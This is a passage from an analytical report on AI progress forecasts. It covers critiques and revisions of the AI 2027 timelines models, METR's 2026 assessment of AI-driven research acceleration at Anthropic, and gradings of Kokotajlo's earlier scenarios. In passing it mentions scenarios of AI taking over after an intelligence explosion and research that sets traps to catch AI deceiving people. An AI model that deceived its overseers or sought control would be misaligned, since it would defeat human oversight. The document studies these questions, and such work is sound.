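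titotal also found the arguments for such a curve weak. METR's trend had sped up in 2024, but that could have been a temporary boost. The authors had suggested that the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it favoured a superexponential curve. titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay makes past progress look faster than it was, which if anything supports the opposite conclusion. Nor do the data pick out one curve. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other had a horizon of a few months by then.

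The model's speed-up from AI-assisted research was also a problem. It applied to every curve, so even the "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

The write-up of the benchmarks and gaps model showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores that reached the level of the best humans in 2026. Instead of this curve, the simulation used dates that the forecasters chose by judgement, with 80% ranges ending in January 2031 for Lifland and November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first accused the forecasters of leaving these dates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised, but maintained that the presentation was misleading.

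The last complaint was about a graph used to publicise the scenario on the *AI 2027* website. It showed a smooth curve rising through METR's data towards a superhuman coder in March 2027. Alexander called the curve the scenario's prediction, and Kokotajlo noted on social media that a new model's result was consistent with it. But neither version of the timelines model had produced the curve, so new data that fit the curve weren't evidence for the timelines model.

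### The authors' reply and what they changed

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed that the graph didn't represent the model. They also dropped the argument from release delays and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. They rejected the claim that the model was useless. They argued that no data exist for several factors that clearly matter, so a forecaster has to estimate them by judgement or leave them out, which is also a judgement. Lifland considered theirs the least bad timelines model available.

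Lifland replied that anyone who starts the simulation with a time horizon of nanoseconds should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, because the argument for it is stronger for long tasks. He told AXRP that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many separate skills, but going from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes few new ones, since an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes for a century can probably do so for longer. He also argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the growth curve must eventually bend upwards.

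This is a fair defence of eventual superexponential growth, but it gives little reason to expect such growth by 2027. In Fithian's analysis, multiplying the time horizon by a given factor became harder for AI as tasks grew from minutes to hours. Lifland calls the shape of the curve one of the method's biggest limitations, but his confidence that the trend is superexponential has risen from 45% to about 90%.

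Lifland first revised the model in May 2025, before titotal's post, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. He changed how it handles diminishing returns, made superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons, and allowed for uncertainty about the 10% figure. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other model. The revised models still gave about a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland put that chance above 10% even without built-in superexponential growth, for anyone who accepted his other assumptions. He and Kokotajlo still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility.

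In December 2025 the authors disclosed a bug in the formula for speed-ups from AI-assisted research. For a speed-up of 1.1 times today and 8.5 times once a superhuman coder exists, they had intended a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code used 3.06. The error had moved the median forecast about nine months earlier. titotal had previously run the same formula backwards and got implausible results. The intended version avoids one of those results because its factor can never fall below 1.

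That month the team also replaced both models. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. The team has since changed its dates again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving at about 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

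### Whether the models produced the story

Alexander wrote that the supplements turn *AI 2027* from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". Many readers concluded that the authors had built the models first and then written the scenario from their results. In the forum discussion of titotal's post, one defender of the scenario said instead that the timelines supplement was like a rough calculation in the middle of a blog post, which the authors used to check that their beliefs weren't crazy. Another commenter took this to mean that the models hadn't generated the story in any meaningful sense.

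Kokotajlo called that false and went through each supplement with Lifland. The scenario used the compute forecast directly. Work on AI goals determined the AI's goals in the race ending, and work on security confirmed that the theft was plausible and shaped its details. The takeoff model supplied the milestones and their multipliers. The date, however, came from Kokotajlo's median and a crude early version of the benchmarks and gaps model. The published timelines model came later and served mostly as a check. Lifland said that model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

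The models shaped much of the story but didn't produce its most famous claim. The timelines model could still have served as a check, since Kokotajlo said the team would have rewritten the story if it had made 2027 look implausible. But the check was weak because the same people chose the model's most important inputs by judgement. One commenter said that with so many adjustable numbers, the team might as well have drawn the graph by hand. Lifland agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason for distrust. He had tried not to tune them to fit his existing beliefs, but admitted that he probably had to some extent. He also said that the modelling had changed his mind. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer to both forecasts saying that they rely substantially on intuition.

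The forecast rests on the judgement of well-informed people, tested against some arithmetic. That judgement has some value, especially when the forecasters have good records, but it isn't the kind of evidence that a simulation with thousands of runs seems to provide. FutureSearch got a median of 2032 from the same benchmarks and gaps model, which shows how much the result depends on who chooses the inputs.

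### Politics and factories

Lifland was surprised that critics concentrated on the timelines model and largely ignored the plot. One reviewer who examined the plot expected it to prove "moderately wrong, but close enough to be scary". The plot assumes that exactly two AI projects are close enough to the lead to matter, which he thought about 20% likely; he expected three to six. It also assumes that warning signs don't make developers much more careful, which he thought 50% likely. If the two assumptions are independent, the chance that both hold is about 10%. A race among five companies could still end as badly as a race between two, so these estimates cast more doubt on the story's details than on its warning.

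Yoshua Bengio defended the scenario on similar grounds, recommending it as a way to notice important questions while remarking that nobody has a crystal ball. Readers can use it that way whether or not they believe its predicted date.

Alexander had his own doubts about the period after superintelligence, when AI transforms industry in about a year in the scenario. The best precedent he could find was Willow Run, the American bomber factory of the Second World War. With nearly unlimited money and political support, Ford was producing a bomber every hour there three years after the government first asked for it. Alexander expected superintelligent AI to obtain the money, the support and the existing car factories, but he remained sceptical that it could do in one year what had taken wartime planners three.

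## METR's 2026 investigation at Anthropic

*AI 2027* had to rely on judgement and surveys to estimate how much AI speeds up research inside a leading company. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff worked at one such company, Anthropic, and were able to examine its records. On November 5 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first outside investigation of its kind. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

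### What METR could see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly for data analysis. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's findings at length, lists what the team received, including benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, records of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. The team also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

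METR never tried the unreleased models and did not ask to, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It did see their scores, which no outsider could have collected. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Release dates would have been misleading because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it.

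The unreleased models also affect the result. Zvi accepts that, based only on public models, one can argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration, published with an earlier Haiku model, was about 1.7. METR estimated 1.9 with the newer internal models included.

### About twice the earlier rate

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's description of the same speedup, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

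The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

This is the scale problem that Chalmers conceded in 2010. A benchmark shows that one model solves more tasks than another, but the distance between them on an index depends on how much harder the extra tasks are. If the hardest tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, the newest models are only slightly ahead. A statistical model requires an assumption about these differences in difficulty, and under different reasonable assumptions the same test results can indicate either steady progress or a near-tripling of the pace.

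The estimate also depends on the choice of models. Bot Mutiny reports that it fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would undermine the estimate of 1.9.

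METR's overall judgement is that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. This judgement draws on interviews and non-public evidence as well as the benchmark result. Press accounts often left out the limit to well-specified tasks. For example, the Associated Press story *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR made no such claim about open-ended work, where nobody can simply grade the answer.

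METR also lists the baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high. If Anthropic improved unusually slowly before October 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with the leading models. A company that is catching up can improve quickly for a while without any feedback loop, because it can learn from what its rivals have already shown to work.

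### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would then be working at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, somewhat less than the doubling in the headlines. If the pace rose only to 1.3, the same 80% would mean that AI sped Anthropic up by less than a quarter.

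METR acknowledges that the 80% is a subjective estimate. The team thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, according to Brinsa, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much of the gain came from AI.

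METR confidently ruled out one cause, faster growth in training compute. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that Claude Mythos Preview's jump might have come from an unusually large training run, in which case progress would later slow again. METR's finding makes that explanation less likely for the period as a whole.

It also makes the acceleration more impressive, if it is real. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing compute and half from better algorithms and data. If the compute half continued at its old pace, progress from algorithms and data would have to triple for the total to double. That would take much more research effort if ideas for better algorithms get harder to find. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

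### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

Anthropic's employees gave a much larger estimate in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions on how much faster AI made them at their own work. The average for the most capable internal model in October was about 12 times. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

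A twelvefold gain at the desk is compatible with a twofold gain for the company, because training runs and queues for chips don't get shorter when researchers work faster. Suppose that work which AI speeds up used to take 55% of the time in a project, and the other 45% doesn't change:

| Gain in personal productivity | Pace of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.70-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.85-fold |
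| 12-fold | 2.02-fold |
| Unlimited | 2.22-fold |

The 55% is an illustrative figure, chosen because it produces a doubling. Under these assumptions, the recent jump from 6-fold to 12-fold would have raised the company's pace by only 9%, though it must have felt enormous to the people involved.

Extra work is also worth less than the work people chose to do first. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. The skipped ideas were presumably less promising, so twelve times as many experiments would bring less than twelve times as many discoveries, even with unlimited chips. The exponent *λ* in the growth equation partly represents this effect.

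People may also mean different things when they report such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having technical staff who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much. Someone who votes "12x" in a Slack poll is probably thinking of the tasks they use AI for, or of how long today's output would have taken by hand. But without AI, much of that output wouldn't have been produced, because it wasn't worth the time.

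Counting code has the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but added that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence. It described the interviews and surveys as consistent with a doubling of progress, but they would also be consistent with an increase by a factor of 1.4 or 3.

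### Why one doubling does not settle the feedback question

A software-only explosion requires *r*, the return to research, to exceed 1. METR's result does not show that *r* exceeds 1, because AI can double the pace of research once even if *r* is well below 1.

In the earlier example, where *λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8, the pace of progress doubles if AI raises research labour 5.7-fold. If AI then does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress slows, and after ten doublings of software efficiency the pace is back to its original level. If instead *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.4, so that *r* = 2, a 2.4-fold increase in labour is enough to double the pace, and progress then keeps accelerating under the same conditions. An investigator who measured the pace just after it doubled would find the same figure in both cases.

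The two worlds would soon diverge. After three more doublings of efficiency, the pace would have dropped by about 19% in the first and risen 2.3-fold in the second. Evidence for *r* > 1 would therefore be a rate that keeps rising from one generation of models to the next, after allowing for growth in staff and chips. METR's main result compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it. The scores of the newest unreleased models favour a lasting shift over a single leap, Brinsa reports, but a lasting shift to a faster, steady pace would not be an intelligence explosion.

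METR found no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months. If that is right, it is the most relevant evidence so far on the compute bottleneck, which Whitfill and Wu had to study with 27 observations and a guess about research computing. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final assessment. It concluded only that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

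Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people. It could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". In October 2026, people at Anthropic were still designing the next model, with a great deal of help from AI, whereas in Good's loop the machine designs its successor.

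### What Anthropic had said

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could automate it completely. By October, METR's staff believed they had found this kind of acceleration.

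In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

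METR also read the private version of the report, where, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and said "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems fair, because the public sentence was true of the central estimate but didn't convey that the estimate was uncertain and close to 2. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

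The line matters because Anthropic has tied its safety policy to such thresholds. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main investigation. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Zvi quotes, saying that, from her reading of the investigation and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

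In September Anthropic published a different kind of measure, the R&D Automation Index, which grades each part of the company's AI research from AL0, where AI plays no role, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, and no area had reached AL5.

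These percentages measure who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require large gains on the work that people still lead, which fits what staff told METR about assistance. The index also depends on how Anthropic divides up its research and on the AI systems that help grade it, a weakness the company acknowledges.

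### What nobody outside can check

METR submitted a full assessment of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether its findings depended on the removed material, which they did. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Someone would need these quantities to estimate *r* or *σ* for a real company. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR's honesty might have drawn a different conclusion from the same files.

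Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument has some force, because publishing a method for faster AI research would be dangerous if an intelligence explosion is possible. But it applies much less to the size of the acceleration than to its causes, and the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the size.

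Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned review of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic reported in September that about 6% of its computing for AI research went to safety work in one week of July. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also said that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future.

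Repeated measurements would help more than another single report. On October 15, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement under which six METR employees work in its offices with internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stands against its scaling policy.

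### Naam's figures on real research tasks

The strongest evidence against reading too much into METR's result comes from other companies. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI agents succeed at tasks researchers gave them, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. In November, Naam used these figures to estimate an 80% time horizon for real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the agents used.

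Forecasters often convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon by assuming that the horizon doubles with about every five points. Naam found that this method gives 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons of minutes he estimated from real tasks. The fast scenario in *AI 2027* was off by a factor of more than 100.

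Part of the gap comes from how METR times tasks. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who knows the codebase may be up to ten times as fast. A task that OpenAI's researchers would finish in 16 minutes could therefore count as more than two hours on METR's scale. Accounting for this still leaves a three- or fourfold gap.

A constant gap would only delay the events forecast, since about seven doublings would make up even a hundredfold shortfall. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be more damaging to the forecasts. He reports that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work lengthened far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If progress on benchmarks no longer brings similar progress on real research, a faster rise in AECI means less for the feedback loop than METR's headline suggests.

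Naam's data are compatible with the assisted doubling that METR described. They come from OpenAI and Google, whereas METR studied Anthropic, which, as Naam rightly complains, has published nothing as detailed. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard for an assistant. An agent that succeeds half the time at a three-hour task saves a lot of labour if a researcher can see within a minute when it has failed. Reliability matters far more once AI works alone, because errors then pass from one step to the next. Naam's figures therefore count mainly against the view that AI will soon do research without people.

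### Forecasts after the report

According to Zvi, many people shortened their timelines because of METR's findings. He changed his own only slightly, since companies had been describing similar things for months. He noted that six weeks earlier, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Others had been further off, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows the subject closely and had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Zvi also endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so legislators could read the unredacted version.

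Zvi thinks the result puts the world several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can improve itself without people. He says there are no clear bottlenecks on the way, while METR was more cautious and said it might be missing important ones. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar date by extending Anthropic's automation index. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

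Todd's projection extrapolates from a six-month rise in an index that one company designed and applied to itself. The rise, from under 1% to 26%, presumably began with the work that was easiest to hand over to AI. The remaining work includes choosing which ideas deserve a large training run, a decision that can't be judged until results arrive months later. If AI is as slow to learn that work as Naam's figures suggest, the index could quickly pass 50% and then stay well below 100% for years.

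## How the 2021 and 2025 scenarios compare with events

A forecast that AI will take over its own research within a year deserves more weight if its authors have been right before. Daniel Kokotajlo has written two dated scenarios that readers can now compare with events. The first runs from 2022 to 2026. The second, *AI 2027*, on which he was lead author, begins in mid-2025, and two of its authors have graded its predictions for that year.

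### The 2021 essay year by year

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) told a story of the next five years, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kokotajlo described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, then the most plausible 2023 to follow it, and so on. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly, and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better.

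Early in 2025 a forum author graded 35 of the claims in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). A year later Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo himself. The main claims compare with events as follows:

| Year | Claim | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into entertaining but erratic chatbots | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November | Right |
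| 2022 | Hype about AI is building | The claim includes no measure of hype | Too vague |
| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue recoups this within a year or so | Costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion | Right |
| 2023 | Self-driving cars don't seem to be coming soon | "Soon" has no date | Too vague |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | xAI trained Grok-2 with about 3 × 10²⁵ | Right |
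| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US had already imposed controls in 2022 | Right |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The factories came late and the shortage got worse | Wrong |
| 2024 | Hype fades and chatbots stop gaining users quickly | Neither happened | Wrong |
| 2024 | AI propaganda and censorship spread widely | Some appeared, but far less than he feared, as far as anyone can tell | Mostly wrong |
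| 2025 | AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy, which leads to useful agents | AI played Diplomacy well in 2022, and agents came from training on coding, maths and web research | Wrong |
| 2025 | Developers let models run longer, in teams, before they answer | This describes reasoning models and agent frameworks | Right |
| 2025 | Researchers set traps to catch AI deceiving people, with confusing results | They did, and argued about the results | Right |
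| 2025 | AI turns out to have written most of a popular post on the forum LessWrong | Neither Kokotajlo nor Collier knew of one | Probably wrong |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do useful work | They do | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Kokotajlo now puts the number in the billions | Right, but too low |
| 2026 | AI hasn't yet accelerated the growth of the world economy | Kokotajlo thinks he slightly underestimated the effect, but he had set no threshold | Too vague |
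| 2026 | The internet splits into ideological territories with their own software | It didn't | Wrong |
| 2026 | Chatbots settle on a shared story about their feelings and their place in the world | Some odd episodes resemble this | Too vague |

The forum author counted the training-run figure among the essay's most impressive predictions, along with the claim that models would not get substantially bigger in 2024. Collier was less impressed by the second claim. She saw some shift towards efficiency that year but pointed out that companies also trained some bigger models.

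The forum author's grades add up to 19 claims right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong, though the published totals for partly right and wrong claims contain addition errors. The share of fully correct claims fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The forum author spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later became Kokotajlo's co-author, so the grading was not entirely independent.

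For comparison, State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, lists 31 hits among 59 of its own one-year predictions, or 53%. Kokotajlo's 54% covers claims up to three years ahead, which should be harder to predict. The two rates can't be compared more closely because the review deliberately picks unusual events, while some of Kokotajlo's claims continue a trend.

Kokotajlo's predictions were most accurate about what AI developers would do and least accurate about how society would respond. He expected technology companies to keep moderating political speech, with help from AI, until their opponents built their own internet. Instead, many companies retreated from moderation, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Kokotajlo also told Collier that he should have roughly estimated the costs and revenue of AI that plays video games with its users, because processing the images is expensive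 and would bring in little revenue.

He rejects the broader criticism that people with short timelines underestimate how long physical things take, and notes that he never predicted robots everywhere. But he did predict many new chip factories by 2024. By the forum author's count, only three of the seven factories that opened between 2022 and 2024 seem able to make chips relevant to AI, and none can make the most advanced ones. This miss matters for *AI 2027* because the scenario's economy after superintelligence depends on building factories very quickly.

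Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) sums up the 2021 essay with "He got it all right", before listing exceptions. This summary, by *AI 2027* contributor Scott Alexander, is too generous. The essay is still remarkable, since few people in 2021 were predicting that revenue from chatbots would cover the cost of training them. Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right. Luck is hard to rule out because people remember only the scenario that came close.

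The essay also ends in 2026, before the most extraordinary events Kokotajlo expected. He later disclosed that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over, with a singularity between 2027 and 2029. Someone who expected rapid progress until 2026 and a plateau afterwards could have written much the same account of those five years. The essay's accuracy is therefore good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading, but much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion.

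### How the authors graded AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. A *pace-of-progress multiplier* of 1 means the two are equal, and 0.5 means actual progress is half as fast.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, a leading company is worth $500 billion by June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months. This took three times as long as in the scenario, so the multiplier is roughly 0.33.

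OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes problems in real software, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, short of the predicted 85%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They based that figure on averages over categories of prediction, which range from 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice can matter when categories differ in size. Suppose one category contains six predictions, each at 90% of the scenario's pace, and two other categories contain one prediction each at 30%. Averaging the eight predictions would give 75%, while averaging the three categories would give 50%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the method that made their predictions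 look less accurate, which counts in their favour.

The timelines model relied most on METR's 80% time horizon. This horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, so the authors can say that progress was on schedule. But it grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the *AI 2027* website, which titotal had shown did not come from the model. Anyone who took that curve as the prediction would conclude that progress was about a third slower than forecast.

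The average also hides slow progress in *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's research and the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Second Thoughts pointed out in a critique that, by the authors' own scoring, uplift had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace. The 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. One of the authors explained in a comment on AI Futures Project (2026) that they had set the starting point too high because they wrote the scenario before METR published a study in which AI slowed programmers down. They now think uplift at the end of 2025 was about where they had originally placed it at the start of that year. The author considered the grade arguably too harsh, but overestimating the starting point was still an error.

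At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of the scenario's takeoff would become 32, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. In July 2026 they added a note estimating the pace at about 75%, based on more recent data. The August estimate of 70–90% is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because by then the group had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result had been disappointing.

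### Gradings by other people

The authors chose the predictions, the measures and the averaging method, so outside gradings are valuable, but they are few and mostly brief. In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the mid-2025 predictions about one month late, but noted that these were the easiest to verify. In March 2026, another reader had GPT-5.4 Pro redo the authors' estimate of 65% and got 70%, but the model started from the authors' figure and adjusted it, so its answer is hardly an independent grading.

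A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the qualitative predictions less strictly than the numerical ones. For example, the scenario describes AI agents that take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and make large changes to code on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo call this fairly accurate in spirit, although they don't think people used agents much in Slack. A stricter grader might have called it half right. They also marked failures, and by August 2026 they accepted that the Chinese government had apparently not merged its companies' research as the scenario had predicted.

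Ordinary forecasters did reasonably well over the same period without writing a scenario. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey respondent expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench, as *AI 2027* did.

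In the most damaging outside comparison, Naam finds that AI's time horizon on real research tasks is far shorter than in the scenario and is growing more slowly. His figures and the authors' grades can both be right, because the grades mostly cover benchmark scores, money and chips rather than real research tasks.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the models behind *AI 2027* with a single model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model covers three successive stages of AI research.

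In the first stage, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon to the level of an *automated coder*, an AI so capable that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. It allows for slower growth in computing power, speed-ups from AI itself, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

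The second stage concerns *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. It ends when AI reaches the level of a *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR), meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The third stage may or may not be an intelligence explosion. Once AI does all the research, better coding adds little, because the company has a limited number of chips for experiments. Progress then depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last, even without more chips. This resembles the condition *r* > 1 in the software feedback model, with better judgement in place of a larger workforce. In some simulations, superintelligence arrives within months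 of the SAR. In others, the acceleration fades until the company gets more computing power.

The authors say that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They also adjust the results by judgement. For example, the model gave a 43% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under three years, and Lifland raised this to 60% because the model leaves out the automation of chip production.

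### How the dates moved

Most of the forecasts are medians, but they refer to different milestones. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the authors use it as their definition of AGI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Original models 2027 and 2028, Lifland 2030 | Lifland allowed for unknown errors in the models |
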